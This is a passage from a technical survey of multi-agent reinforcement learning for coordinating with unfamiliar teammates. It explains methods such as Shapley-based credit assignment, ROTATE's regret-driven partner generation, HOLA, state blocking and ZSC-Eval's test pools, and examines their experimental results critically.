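The Shapley value has a more natural use when the members do act together. In multi-agent learning, it can be used to decide how much credit each agent should get for a shared reward. In Forced Coordination, for example, it takes both cooks to make a 20-point soup. Each cook contributes 0 when arriving first and 20 when arriving second, so each has a Shapley value of 10, the average of the two.

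*Open Ad Hoc Teamwork with Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) studies a learning agent whose temporary teammates may join or leave. The paper builds on affinity games, in which numbers on the links between agents describe how much they gain from being in a group together. Its method, CIAO, uses a solution concept called DVSC instead of the Shapley value. The paper also gives a theoretical reason for representing the value of a team's joint action with a coordination graph.

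*Shapley Machine* deals with teams in which the designer controls only some of the agents. At the start of each game, the program draws a team from a pool of controlled agents and a pool of uncontrolled ones, so the number and behaviour of the uncontrolled agents can change. Yang Li, the lead author of the COLE papers, is a co-author. Shapley Machine uses the Shapley value to assign credit within a team, whereas COLE uses it to choose training partners.

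Calculating the value directly would require estimates for every possible subteam. Wang and colleagues instead train each agent's value estimate, Vᵢ, to satisfy the axioms. For efficiency, they replace the team reward R with an individual one:

Rᵢ = R − Σ [Vⱼ(s) − γVⱼ(s′)]

The sum runs over the agent's teammates j, and s and s′ are the states before and after the step. If a teammate's expected future reward falls during a step, the formula counts the drop as reward the teammate has just collected. Suppose that γ = 1, the team earns 6 points, and the only teammate's estimate falls from 20 to 16. The teammate gets credit for 4 points, and the agent gets the other 2. An additional training term pushes the sum of the individual estimates toward the team's value.

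The network's design gives symmetry because agents of the same type with the same teammates receive the same inputs, so they get the same estimate. For additivity, the program learns from a weighted average of n-step returns. An n-step return adds the actual rewards over the next n steps to the current estimate of everything after that. Wang and colleagues match longer returns to larger coalitions and average as many returns as there are non-empty coalitions, which is 2³ − 1 = 7 for a team of three and 31 for a team of five.

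This last step is an assumption that doesn't follow from the axioms. In the model, every coalition's term has the same value for the full team, so the values don't tie a coalition to a particular number of steps. The experiments give this assumption some support. In a simple game with three agents, 7 returns worked best among the numbers tested, but in a StarCraft battle of five against six, 20 did as well as the predicted 31.

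Wang and colleagues compared Shapley Machine with POAM, the method it builds on, using five training runs per task. Shapley Machine scored higher in testing in the three-agent game and in two of the StarCraft battles. In the two largest battles, eight against nine and ten against eleven, it only matched POAM. The teams of eight and ten have 255 and 1,023 possible coalitions, too many for the theory to guide the number of returns in practice, so they set that number to the length of a game.

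The successor paper, *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), divides a team's value into two parts. Internal cooperation comes from coalitions that contain only controlled agents, and external teamwork comes from those that include at least one stranger. In a team of five with two controlled agents, 3 of the 31 coalitions are internal and 28 are external. Training that ignores the external part treats the team as if only the controlled agents affected its value.

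This paper reports that its method learns faster and performs better with unfamiliar agent types and conventions than the methods it builds on. It also tests a variant called the Banzhaf Machine, which drops the efficiency axiom, so the agents' shares no longer have to add up to the team's value. The variant did better in some settings, so satisfying every axiom is not always an advantage, even in a real team.

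Both papers assume superadditive games, in which a larger team is never worth less than its parts. The assumption is more plausible for agents who act together than for COLE's averages, but it can still fail. In a narrow kitchen, a stranger who blocks the way to the pot can leave the team with fewer soups than one good cook would make alone. The 2025 paper notes that negative coalition weights would cover a wider class of games, but leaves their design to future work.

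## Open-ended training by regret, co-evolution and changing tasks

COLE gives an agent the most practice with partners that cooperate badly. But a low score is a poor guide to how much the agent can still learn, because some partners score badly with everyone. Suppose the best possible score with partner A is 20 and the agent gets 18, while the best with partner B is 200 and the agent gets 120. Sampling by low score picks A, although perfect training with A would gain only 2 points, compared with 80 for B.

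Regret is the best score achievable with a partner minus the agent's score with that partner. It is 2 for partner A and 80 for partner B, so sampling by regret picks B.

Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, point out that training on regret instead of score makes no difference when the mixture of partners is fixed. The best achievable scores don't depend on the agent, so minimizing average regret is the same as maximizing the average score. Regret matters when the training method chooses the partners or when the goal concerns the worst case.

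Training can't always reduce high regret. Suppose two agents each grab one of two objects at the same moment and score 1 point only if they take different ones. Partner 1 always takes object 1, and partner 2 always takes object 2. An agent that takes object 1 with probability p has a regret of p with partner 1 and 1 − p with partner 2, so its worst regret is at least 1/2. A method that always picked the partner with the highest regret would keep training the agent on a loss that can't be removed.

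### What a worst-case objective guarantees

A designer who doesn't know which partners to expect can aim for the best worst case, measured either by score or by regret:

- **Maximin score:** choose π to maximize the lowest J(π, p) over all partners p.
- **Minimax regret:** choose π to minimize the highest J(BR(p), p) − J(π, p) over all partners p, where BR(p) is the best response to p.

Maximin and minimax regret can favour different agents. Suppose the best possible score with partner B is 200. One agent scores 20 with partner A and 100 with B, while another scores 18 and 195. Maximin favours the first agent because its worst score is higher, 20 against 18. Minimax regret favours the second because its worst regret is 5, against 100 for the first. With A, B or any mixture of the two, the first agent will average at least 20 points, and the second will average within 5 points of the best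 possible. Neither guarantee extends to other partners.

A partner with whom no agent can score well can lower the score guarantee without changing the regret guarantee. If no agent can score more than 1 point with partner C, adding C to the set reduces the score guarantee to at most 1 point. The regret guarantee stays at 5 because, if scores cannot be negative, an agent's regret with C is at most 1 point.

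Victor Villin and two co-authors proposed a minimax approach to ad hoc teamwork in 2025. Wang and colleagues describe it as learning how often to sample each teammate from an existing population in order to raise the worst-case score. Its guarantee therefore covers the teammates in that population. ROTATE, Wang and colleagues' method, creates new teammates and aims for low regret with every competent one, meaning every teammate that reaches some minimum score with its best response. This guarantee would be much broader, but it would require exact solutions, which neural network training doesn't provide. Measuring regret, unlike measuring a score, also requires a best response to each partner.

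### How ROTATE generates partners

ROTATE starts with an empty collection of teammates and repeats three steps:

1. Freeze the ego agent and train a new teammate from scratch, along with a second network that learns to be its best response. The teammate's objective rewards it for raising the ego agent's regret.
2. Add the teammate to the collection, which keeps all the earlier ones.
3. Freeze the teammates and train the ego agent with partners drawn uniformly from the collection.

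Drawing partners uniformly avoids concentrating training on those whose regret cannot fall. If the ego agent still can't handle an old convention, the next teammate can learn that convention again, making it more common in the collection.

Maximizing regret alone can produce useless teammates. In a small game from Wang and colleagues, the teammate chooses between a move that earns the team 5 points whatever the ego agent does and a move that earns 1 point only if the ego agent replies correctly. The 5-point move leaves no regret, so a regret-maximizing teammate chooses the 1-point move unless the ego agent always replies correctly.

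A competence bonus corrects this. The teammate now maximizes

regret + λ × (its score with its best response)

where λ sets the weight of the bonus. In the small game, the 5-point move is worth 5λ and the other at most 1 + λ, so any λ above 1/4 makes the 5-point move the better choice.

Wang and colleagues prove a general version. Let R_max be the highest score any teammate can reach with its best response, and R_min the lowest score any teammate can produce with the current ego agent. A teammate that maximizes the objective then scores at least

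(λR_max + R_min)/(λ + 1)

with its best response. The proof is short. Regret is never negative, so the maximum of the objective is at least λR_max. If S is the teammate's score with its best response and C its score with the ego agent, then S − C + λS ≥ λR_max. Since C is at least R_min, rearranging gives the bound. With R_max = 200 and R_min = 0, λ = 1 guarantees 100 points and λ = 3 guarantees 150.

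The bonus still allows sabotage, because the best response may never enter the situations that the ego agent creates. Wang and colleagues imagine a robot cook in a narrow kitchen that stops for the rest of the game whenever anyone comes too close. Its best response keeps its distance and scores well, so the robot counts as competent. An ego agent that comes too close earns no further reward, which raises its regret.

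ROTATE therefore also measures regret and competence from the middle of games. The teammate plays some games entirely with the ego agent and others entirely with its best response. In the rest, one of these partners replaces the other partway through. Training raises the teammate's score when the best response finishes the game and lowers it when the ego agent does. If the robot cook has already stopped, its best response takes over a blocked kitchen and scores nothing either. Regret from that point is zero, so the robot loses its bonus and no longer gains by stopping.

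A second theorem bounds competence under this objective, but only on average across the situations that arise in training, so a teammate could still be useless in a few of them.

A five-step game tested the change. Each player picks heads, tails or sabotage, and a match on heads or tails earns 1 point. If either player picks sabotage, the team loses a point and the game ends. With regret measured only from the start and no bonus, the last teammate chose sabotage almost every time in over a third of the 341 possible situations. Under ROTATE's objective, the probability of sabotage was close to zero in all of them. Adding the bonus to regret from the start did not eliminate sabotage, which had an average probability of 21% even at λ = 5.

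### ROTATE against other methods

Wang and colleagues tested ROTATE in the five standard Overcooked kitchens and in a foraging game where two agents must work together to collect each of three pieces of food. The 9 to 13 test partners per task came from self-play, hand-written programs and BRDiv, an earlier method that trains partners for high self-play and low cross-play. The table shows average scores over six training runs, as the percentage of food eaten for foraging and points for Overcooked.

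| Task | ROTATE | CoMeDi | COLE | Fictitious co-play | Minimax Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 89.5 | 85.8 | 82.5 | 77.9 | 19.0 |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 145.2 | 127.1 | 129.0 | 107.9 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 168.3 | 172.7 | 181.6 | 258.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 71.7 | 50.0 | 72.1 | 64.6 |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 111.6 | 101.6 | 78.3 | 77.9 |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 103.5 | 77.7 | 83.1 | 36.3 |

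Minimax Return gives the most direct evidence on whether to train teammates for low scores or for regret. It uses the same loop as ROTATE, but its teammates learn to make the ego agent's score as low as possible. It did very badly in foraging and Forced Coordination, where an unhelpful partner can keep the team at zero, so the ego agent has little to learn from. It did best in Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can make soup alone and the ego agent learns to rely on itself by practicing with unhelpful partners.

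This comparison supports using regret rather than low scores, but it doesn't isolate the effect of regret, because ROTATE also uses the competence bonus and mid-game starts. When Wang and colleagues removed both and kept only regret measured from the start of the game, the ego agent did worse on every task except Asymmetric Advantages. Restoring the bonus alone narrowed the gap on four of the six tasks, so some of ROTATE's advantage comes from having competent teammates.

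ROTATE's lead over CoMeDi was small in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination, where a random ROTATE run was not reliably better than a random CoMeDi run. But ROTATE was more consistent across partners. With its worst test partner in Coordination Ring, it reached 42% of the best known score for that partner, compared with 28% for CoMeDi and 22% for COLE.

The researchers reimplemented all the methods with the same learning algorithm and gave nearly all of them the same number of training steps, between 240 and 440 million depending on the task. The exception was fictitious co-play, which had a population of about 110 agents, close to the size in its original paper. CoMeDi had ten partners and BRDiv only three or four, because larger populations took too long or failed to train.

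ROTATE's estimates of regret are rough. To check the best responses in Counter Circuit, Wang and colleagues trained new ones for five teammates, using twice as many steps. The new networks scored between 29 points less and 23 points more than the originals. These differences averaged close to zero, but some were large relative to the regret being estimated, which peaked at only 25 to 50 points. In Asymmetric Advantages, estimated regret stayed below zero after the eighth round. True regret can't be negative, so the supposed best responses were worse than the ego agent.

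Wang and colleagues also trained a new agent on ROTATE's finished collection of teammates. The original ego agent had trained alongside the collection as it grew. The new agent matched it on three tasks but did worse in the Counter Circuit, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination kitchens. The collection is therefore useful as an ordinary fixed population, though less effective in those kitchens.

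### Agents and partners that evolve together

Co-evolution is an older way of letting partners change during training. Ke Xue and co-authors introduced MAZE in 2022 for teams whose members have different abilities. It evolves a population of ego agents alongside a population of partners. ROTATE has only one ego agent, but it also alternates between improving the agent and changing the partners.

If both sides change and neither keeps its old partners, the agent can forget earlier conventions and training can cycle, as self-play does in rock-paper-scissors. When Wang and colleagues removed ROTATE's collection of old teammates, scores with unfamiliar partners fell on every task except Asymmetric Advantages, which suggests that the agent was forgetting.

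A second example is their version of PAIRED, a method originally designed to generate training environments. It trains the ego agent, one partner and the partner's best response at the same time, and keeps no earlier partners. It scored 50.5 in Forced Coordination, compared with 107.0 for ROTATE. Forgetting may not be the only cause of the low score, because PAIRED's partners also maximize regret only from the start of the game.

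### Teams of three or more

Scores for pairs may be no guide to how larger teams perform. If catching a fast target takes three drones, every pair scores zero. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales*, therefore use a hypergraph, a network in which one edge can join any number of nodes. Yang Li, the first author, also led the COLE work. HOLA-Drone, an earlier version of the method for drone teams, dates from 2024.

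Each node of the hypergraph is a strategy, and each edge is a possible team, weighted by its average score. In the preference hypergraph, every strategy has one outgoing edge for each team size, leading to the other members of the best team it belongs to. The centrality of strategy i is

η(i) = Σ d_l(i) / [(n − 1)K]

where d_l(i) is the number of strategies that point to i in teams of size l, n is the number of strategies, and K is the number of team sizes in the sum. If all teams are pairs, this is the share of other strategies that prefer i, which equals 1 minus COLE's preference centrality. The hypergraph is therefore a true generalization of the preference graph, but with the scale reversed, so that 1 is the best value.

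Here is an invented example with four strategies and teams of three:

| Team | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Score** | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

Strategies 1, 2 and 3 all do best together, and strategy 4 does best with 2 and 3. Strategies 2 and 3 therefore both have η = 1, strategy 1 has 2/3 and strategy 4 has 0. Two strategies can now share a perfect rating, which is impossible when teams are pairs and the population has more than two strategies. Like COLE's measure, the rating ignores how large the differences in score are. Strategy 4 gets 0 even though its best team scores only 1 point less than the best team without it.

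The training method, HOLA, chooses partners with a low Myerson value more often. The Myerson value is a variant of the Shapley value for players in a network, and Li and colleagues show that it equals the sum of the Shapley values for each team size. Their formula simplifies further because they define a coalition's value as the total score of all the teams it contains. When strategies join a coalition one at a time, a team's score is added only when its last member joins, and each member of a team of size l is last in 1/l of the possible orders. A strategy's Myerson value is therefore the sum of its teams' scores, each divided by the team's size.

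This avoids the problem that self-play scores caused in COLE's solver, because no team contains the same strategy twice. HOLA also makes each strategy's probability inversely proportional to its value, so the probabilities have no ceiling, unlike COLE's. If one of 50 strategies has half the value of the others, the agent meets it 3.9% of the time instead of 2%. However, the scores include penalties for collisions and other violations, so a value could be zero or negative, which would make the probabilities unusable.

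The simplified formula also makes one experiment hard to interpret. Li and colleagues replaced the Myerson value with a strategy's average score and found that the agents caught fewer targets and collided more often. But if there is only one team size and the simulator has scored every possible team, the two rules give identical probabilities. The difference in performance may come from training with several team sizes, from gaps in the table of team scores, or from chance.

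The experiments used a pursuit game in which three drones chase two targets that move twice as fast. When two of the three drones were unfamiliar teammates, HOLA caught both targets in 82% of games, compared with 72% for fictitious co-play. When the obstacle layout was also new, HOLA succeeded in 44.0% of games and population-based training in 42.7%, a difference of two games out of 150.

In a harder test, teammates joined or left during the game. HOLA's capture rate was about 73% in a familiar arena and 85% in unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar arenas were apparently easier because they had three obstacles instead of one, and so more corners for trapping a target. With simulated four-legged robots, the rates were 57.2% and 62.6%, roughly 6 to 10 points above the closest rival. The discussion of these results does not mention fictitious co-play, the strongest rival in the fixed-team test.

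The trained networks also controlled real drones and four-legged robots without further training, although motion-capture cameras supplied the positions and a central computer chose the moves. HOLA's training varied partners, arenas and team sizes together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

ROTATE also has a version for larger teams, but it doesn't use a preference graph. In a foraging game with two controlled agents and two unfamiliar ones, it scored 0.887, compared with 0.672 for CoMeDi.

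### Varying the task instead of the partner

A rival idea is that training on many different tasks teaches an agent to coordinate better than training with many different partners. Kunal Jha and five co-authors proposed one such method, cross-environment cooperation, in 2025. The agent trains by self-play, without a population of partners, in a kitchen that keeps changing. A habit such as "always use the left pot" is useless in a kitchen with only one pot, so the agent has to learn more general rules, such as filling whichever pot is empty.

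Conventions that work in every task can remain even when the task changes during training. Two copies of an agent can pass each other on the right in every kitchen, but they will collide with a stranger who passes on the left. Other-play avoids this if the game has a left-right symmetry, because it renames left and right differently for each player. In cross-environment cooperation, both copies see the same changed kitchen, so they can keep passing on the right.

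*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared cross-environment cooperation with several other methods, including the paper's own, which the next subsection describes. The scores are cross-play averages, with ten training runs per method.

| | Self-play | Fictitious co-play | Cross-environment cooperation | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 30 million | 30 million | 3 billion | 30 million |
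| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |

Cross-environment cooperation beat ordinary self-play in all four kitchens, which suggests that varying the task helps. It beat fictitious co-play only in Coordination Ring, despite training for a hundred times as many steps as the 30 million given for fictitious co-play. That figure appears to leave out the training of fictitious co-play's ten self-play partners, which took up to 30 million steps each.

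The comparison is not a strong test of varied tasks, because Kang and colleagues list only five environments for this method, based on the five standard kitchens. A fair test would give both approaches the same total number of steps, and increase the number of kitchens for one and the number of partners for the other.

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) varied both the kitchens and the partners. It generated 6,000 small kitchens and used earlier versions of the agent as partners. For each partner, the program kept a list of up to 1,000 kitchens where the pair had scored worst. It then chose the partner with the lowest score on its list and favoured that partner's hardest kitchens.

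This method earned more points with a human proxy in five new kitchens than methods that selected kitchens by regret. Two of those regret methods did worse in cross-play than choosing kitchens at random. In a test with 20 people, the low-score method came first in all but the hardest of the five kitchens.

These results seem to contradict those of ROTATE, but the two teams measured regret differently. You and colleagues used positive value loss, which measures how much better games go than the agent predicted. An agent that expects 120 points with partner B and gets 120 has almost no positive value loss, even though its regret is 80. The measure doesn't compare the agent with a best response, so it can miss a better way of playing that the agent has never tried. The regret method's list of kitchens also filled up with easy ones as training went on. The experiment is evidence against this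 estimate of regret, but only weak evidence about regret itself.

You et al. acknowledge that choosing by lowest score can select kitchens and partners that are too difficult to learn from, which is the problem with partner A. All the methods in their experiment trained on the same set of kitchens, so the experiment compared ways of choosing tasks and did not test whether varied tasks work better than varied partners.

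### State blocking

Kang and colleagues' state blocking method changes the task for the partners only. It picks a situation from earlier games and penalizes a group of partners for getting close to it. They still have to make soup, so they look for another way to do it. In Coordination Ring, for example, a penalty for being on one side of the ring could make a cook go round the other way.

One network learns to play under all these penalties and receives the blocked situations as part of its input. The ego agent trains in the original game, without penalties. Half of its partners are copies of itself, and the other half are the first network with various situations blocked. The ego agent's input doesn't include its partner's blocked situations.

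Some situations are essential to the task. A cook who can't pick up a dish can't serve soup, and makes a poor training partner. The program therefore estimates the value gap ΔV, the expected score lost by blocking a situation, and selects situations to block with probability proportional to e^(−βΔV). Early in training β is 0, so all situations are equally likely to be blocked. By the end β is 1, and a situation with a value gap of 1 point is about 7.4 times as likely to be blocked as one with a gap of 3.

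The method resembles hidden-utility self-play, but it takes its situations from recorded play, so the designer doesn't have to list relevant events. This may help explain its large lead in Coordination Ring, where partners differ in their routes.

State blocking had an even larger lead in a game where four agents start at the centre of a grid and must each reach a different one of four goals. There are 24 ways to assign the goals, and each training run tends to settle on one of its own. Self-play agents scored 990 with their own partners but 77 with agents from other runs. Agents trained with state blocking scored 982 with their own partners and 957 in cross-play, where no other method exceeded 236.

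Kang and colleagues tested the method in the Counter Circuit kitchen with parts removed or changed. The full version scored 168. Choosing blocked situations uniformly reduced the score to 119, and removing the self-play partners reduced it to 69. Removing the partners that avoid blocked situations reduced it to 38, the same score as the random-action method of Yan and colleagues, which the remaining method closely resembles. The blocked situations therefore account for most of the improvement.

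The comparison with other methods was less even. Kang and colleagues tuned the penalty size and the number of blocked situations separately for each kitchen, but followed the official implementations for the other methods. They chose these settings from experiments in the kitchens they also used for the final scores. Their cross-play tests also paired agents trained by the same method, so each method faced different partners. In a further test with partners from other methods, state blocking again had the highest average in both Overcooked and the four-goal game.

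## Choosing test partners and scoring an agent against them

A coordination score depends on the test partners as well as on the agent. In the lever game, an agent trained with other-play scores 0.9 with other agents trained the same way and 0 with self-play agents, and both results are correct. Anyone comparing training methods therefore has to choose the partners, then decide how to weight points scored with easy partners relative to points scored with difficult ones.

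### Same algorithm, other algorithms or a fixed pool

Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, distinguish two kinds of cross-play:

- **Within one algorithm:** both agents come from separate runs of the same algorithm.
- **Between algorithms:** the agent's partner comes from any other algorithm in the experiment.

The signalling game from the first section shows how far the two scores can diverge. Suppose one firm's program always assigns the signals A to D to the numbers 1 to 4 in alphabetical order, and another firm's program always assigns them in reverse. Agents from different runs of the same program score a perfect 16 together, but agents from different firms agree on none of the four numbers and score −16. Both programs rely on labels, which the original problem forbids, but a test that changes only the random seed cannot detect this.

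Lucas and Allen found a similar pattern in two-player Hanabi. They paired 128 agents from nine algorithms with one another and ran 2,500 games for each pairing. Their own method, Any-Play, gives one player a random number at the start of each training game and rewards the pair when the other player can guess it. The first player therefore learns a different style of play for each number, and the second learns to work with all of them. The second player is the agent used in the tests.

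The table shows six of the nine algorithms. The base method is the one Hu and colleagues added other-play to in 2020. The last column covers only partners from three algorithms that were not designed for playing with strangers.

| Method | Self-play | Same algorithm | Other algorithms | Ordinary algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base method | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| Independent Q-learning | 23.8 | 11.9 | 11.1 | – |
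| Base, auxiliary task | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| Base, auxiliary task, other-play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| Base, auxiliary task, Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

Of the nine methods, off-belief learning scored highest when its agents were paired with partners trained by the same algorithm and lowest when they were paired with partners trained by other algorithms. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.24 across the nine. Adding other-play to the version with the auxiliary task raised the within-algorithm score by 4.4 points but did not raise the between-algorithm score.

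The choice of partners explains some of this. Of the 104 agents that Lucas and Allen took from earlier work, 74 were variants of the base method, which off-belief learning doesn't use. With the three partners in the comparison described earlier, level-4 off-belief agents averaged 14 to 22 points, although the two papers may score lost games differently. Lucas and Allen warn that between-algorithm scores from different pools are not comparable, and that a researcher can tilt a pool towards a favoured method.

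Even among agents trained with the same algorithm, cross-play scores depend on what differs between the training runs. For a test with people, Hu and colleagues downloaded a self-play Hanabi agent that averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in random seed. Their own twelve base-method agents, whose networks also differed, averaged 2.52 in cross-play. The comparison is imperfect because they had picked the downloaded agent for its high cross-play score.

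The narrower test, which pairs agents with partners from the same training process, is still common. In 2026, Kang and colleagues defined their problem as coordination with such partners, although they also tried partners from other methods. In between-algorithm tests, no two methods face quite the same partners, which was also a drawback of COLE's comparison with other methods. A held-out pool avoids this by setting aside one fixed group of partners for testing every method, but someone has to choose those partners.

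### How ZSC-Eval builds a pool

In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object to most of the commonly used test partners. Self-play agents resemble the populations that many methods train with, so they are hardly new to the agent being tested. Random agents are unfamiliar but have no skill. Scripted partners take a lot of work to write for each new game. ZSC-Eval instead generates its pool of partners in three steps.

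The first step is to train candidates that prefer certain behaviour. Each candidate maximizes the game's own reward plus a randomly weighted sum of events, like the hidden reward in hidden-utility self-play. In Overcooked, a candidate may gain 10 points or lose 20 whenever it takes an onion from the dispenser. At most three weights are nonzero, which rules out very strange preferences, and keeping the game's reward in the sum discourages sabotage. Each candidate trains alongside a second agent that receives only the game's reward and learns the best response to the candidate. Wang and colleagues generated up to 194 candidates per kitchen and dropped any that could not complete a delivery with their best response.

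The second step selects a subset of partners whose best responses are varied. Let θᵢ be the list of average event counts for the best response to partner i. The best-response diversity of a set of partners is

BR-Div = det(K), where Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ

If each list is drawn as an arrow, the determinant is the squared volume of the shape the arrows span. It is zero if two best responses have the same counts. For two partners and two events, it equals (a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)², where a and b are the counts for the two best responses.

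Suppose the best response to partner X places 9 onions and delivers no soups, the best response to Y places 8 and delivers 1, and the best response to Z places none and delivers 3. The diversity is 81 for X and Y, 576 for Y and Z, and 729 for X and Z, so a designer choosing two partners would take X and Z. With many candidates there are too many subsets to check, so the program samples subsets with probability proportional to their determinants and keeps the best one it finds.

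The third step adds earlier checkpoints of the selected partners, saved when they scored about half as much with their best responses. The final pools had 20 or 30 partners, depending on the kitchen.

Best-response diversity still relies on event counts, so, like hidden-utility self-play, it cannot distinguish cooks who circle the Coordination Ring in opposite directions. The determinant is also zero for any set with more partners than event types, so it cannot compare sets that large. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the designer has to choose the events by hand and can hardly list every situation that matters.

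### Best-response proximity

ZSC-Eval divides the agent's score with each partner by the score of that partner's best response:

BR-Prox(π, p) = J(π, p) / J(BR(p), p)

A value of 1 means that the agent does as well with partner p as the best response to p does. Scoring agents relative to the best response keeps skilled partners, with whom every agent earns many points, from dominating the average.

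Take two partners, A and B, whose best responses score 200 and 40:

| | Score with A | Score with B | Mean score | Mean proximity | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent X** | 180 | 10 | 95 | 0.575 | 25 |
| **Agent Y** | 130 | 36 | 83 | 0.775 | 37 |

Agent X has the higher mean score, and agent Y has the higher mean proximity. Mean regret also favors X, since it always ranks agents in the same order as mean score when the partners are fixed. Proximity is the better measure if working well with each partner matters equally. Mean score is better if the points themselves matter, such as the number of meals a kitchen serves.

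The ranking depends on how accurately the best responses are computed. Suppose training missed a better response to partner B, one that would score 120 instead of 40. The true mean proximities are then 0.49 for X and 0.48 for Y, which reverses the order. An agent can also score above 1 if it outperforms a badly trained best response. Such errors are likely in practice, as the retrained best responses in the ROTATE experiments showed.

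Wang and colleagues combine the results with the inter-quartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. This makes the result more stable but can hide complete failures. An agent with a proximity of 0.8 with six partners and 0 with two others still gets an inter-quartile mean of 0.8. The discarded lowest quarter is the most important part of the test for a system that must never fail badly with a stranger.

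### Rankings in Overcooked and football

Wang and colleagues tested seven methods in nine Overcooked kitchens, with three population sizes for the methods that use a population, which gives 27 rankings by proximity. The average ranks below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Method | Times ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-utility self-play | 13 | 2.0 |
| Maximum entropy training | 8 | 2.4 |
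| Fictitious co-play | 1 | 3.9 |
| Trajectory diversity | 2 | 3.9 |
| COLE | 2 | 4.6 |
| Random-action partner (Yan and colleagues) | 1 | 4.6 |
| Self-play | 0 | 6.5 |

The winner had an advantage because its training partners come from much the same procedure as ZSC-Eval's test partners. Wang and colleagues themselves call the two procedures analogous.

COLE's result is hard to interpret for a different reason. Wang and colleagues replaced its Shapley solver with a ranking based on rewards to save time. The Shapley solver usually did better in COLE's own experiments, so the full method might have ranked higher. Wang and colleagues also ran the random-action method without its partner-prediction module.

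They repeated the test in a football simulation where three attackers try to score against a defender and a goalkeeper. Self-play had a proximity of 0.20 and the random-action method 0.66. COLE had 0.75, fictitious co-play and maximum entropy training 0.78, hidden-utility self-play 0.80 and trajectory diversity 0.81. The 95% confidence intervals of the last five methods all overlap, so the test shows that training with a population helps but not which population is best.

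How well the test separated the methods depended heavily on the kitchen. In Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, even self-play did well. The methods differed more in kitchens where the cooks share more equipment or get in each other's way, such as Blocked Corridor, whose two halves are joined by a passage one cook wide. The differences also grew when Wang and colleagues added several recipes to three of the older kitchens. A larger population clearly helped only in these multi-recipe kitchens, and COLE and fictitious co-play gained nothing from the last increase in size.

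All the methods came closer to the best response with moderately skilled partners than with experts, and larger populations helped less with experts. Wang and colleagues suggest that current methods produce too few kinds of expert partners for training.

### Partners trained with different rewards

Most tests pair agents trained on the same reward, but companies that build robots or cars for the same job would probably use different rewards. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (Powell, Yu and Tokekar, 2026) studies partners that have the same final goal but different reward shaping, the extra points designers give during training for useful intermediate steps. In its Overcooked experiments, six weights between 0 and 10 set the rewards for actions such as putting an ingredient in a pot or standing near the dishes.

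Their method trains a separate population for each of ten sets of weights, using trajectory diversity, and a best response to each population. During play, the ten best responses vote and the agent takes the most popular action. The researchers compared four ways of choosing the ten sets:

- **Random:** draw every weight independently.
- **Stratified grid:** divide the range of each weight into ten equal parts, and use each part exactly once.
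- **Surrogate network:** train a small network on 41 earlier results to predict scores, then pick the best of 1,000 random sets.
- **Language model:** show Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 41 results and ask for ten sets that are both good and varied.

The test partners came from a standard learning method with randomly drawn weights. The table shows average game scores, excluding shaping points.

| Method | Random3 | Random0_Medium | Unident_S |
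|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory diversity | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| Hidden-utility self-play | 26.8 | 14.8 | 24.9 |
| Trajectory diversity, ten voters with one shaping | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Ten random shapings | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Ten from the language model | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |
| Ten from the surrogate network | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |
| Ten from the stratified grid | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |

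Powell and colleagues report gains of 62% to 119% over ten voters trained with the same reward shaping, which is the right comparison for isolating the effect of different rewards. Voting alone more than tripled the score in Random3, where it accounts for 42% of the best method's total improvement over plain trajectory diversity. Its share is 48% in Random0_Medium and 24% in Unident_S.

The comparison with hidden-utility self-play is much less fair, because that method had only one agent and no vote. Hidden-utility self-play scored about the same as plain trajectory diversity in Powell and colleagues' experiment but ranked well above it in ZSC-Eval, even though the experiment used ZSC-Eval's code. This is another sign that rankings depend on the partners and kitchens in the test.

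Variety in the weights alone did not predict success. The surrogate network chose the least varied sets but still scored highest in two kitchens. The random sets came from the same range as the test partners' weights but scored lowest of the four in two kitchens. Ten random draws can easily leave part of that range uncovered, which the stratified grid prevents.

### Counting the cost of learning a partner's habits

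A zero-shot score covers only the first meeting. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*, propose a measure for agents that keep learning over repeated games with the same partner. If learner i scores C_t(i, j) in game t with partner j, its adaptation regret after T games is

R_T(i, j) = T × C*_j − E[C₁(i, j) + C₂(i, j) + … + C_T(i, j)]

where C*_j is an upper bound on the score with that partner. With T = 1, this is just the points lost at the first meeting.

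Suppose the bound is 25. One learner scores 12 in every game, while another scores 5 in each of the first ten games and 20 in each game after that. After ten games their regrets are 130 and 200. From then on, the first learner's regret grows by 13 a game and the second's by 5, so the second has the lower total from game 19 onwards. Which learner is better therefore depends on how long the partnership will last.

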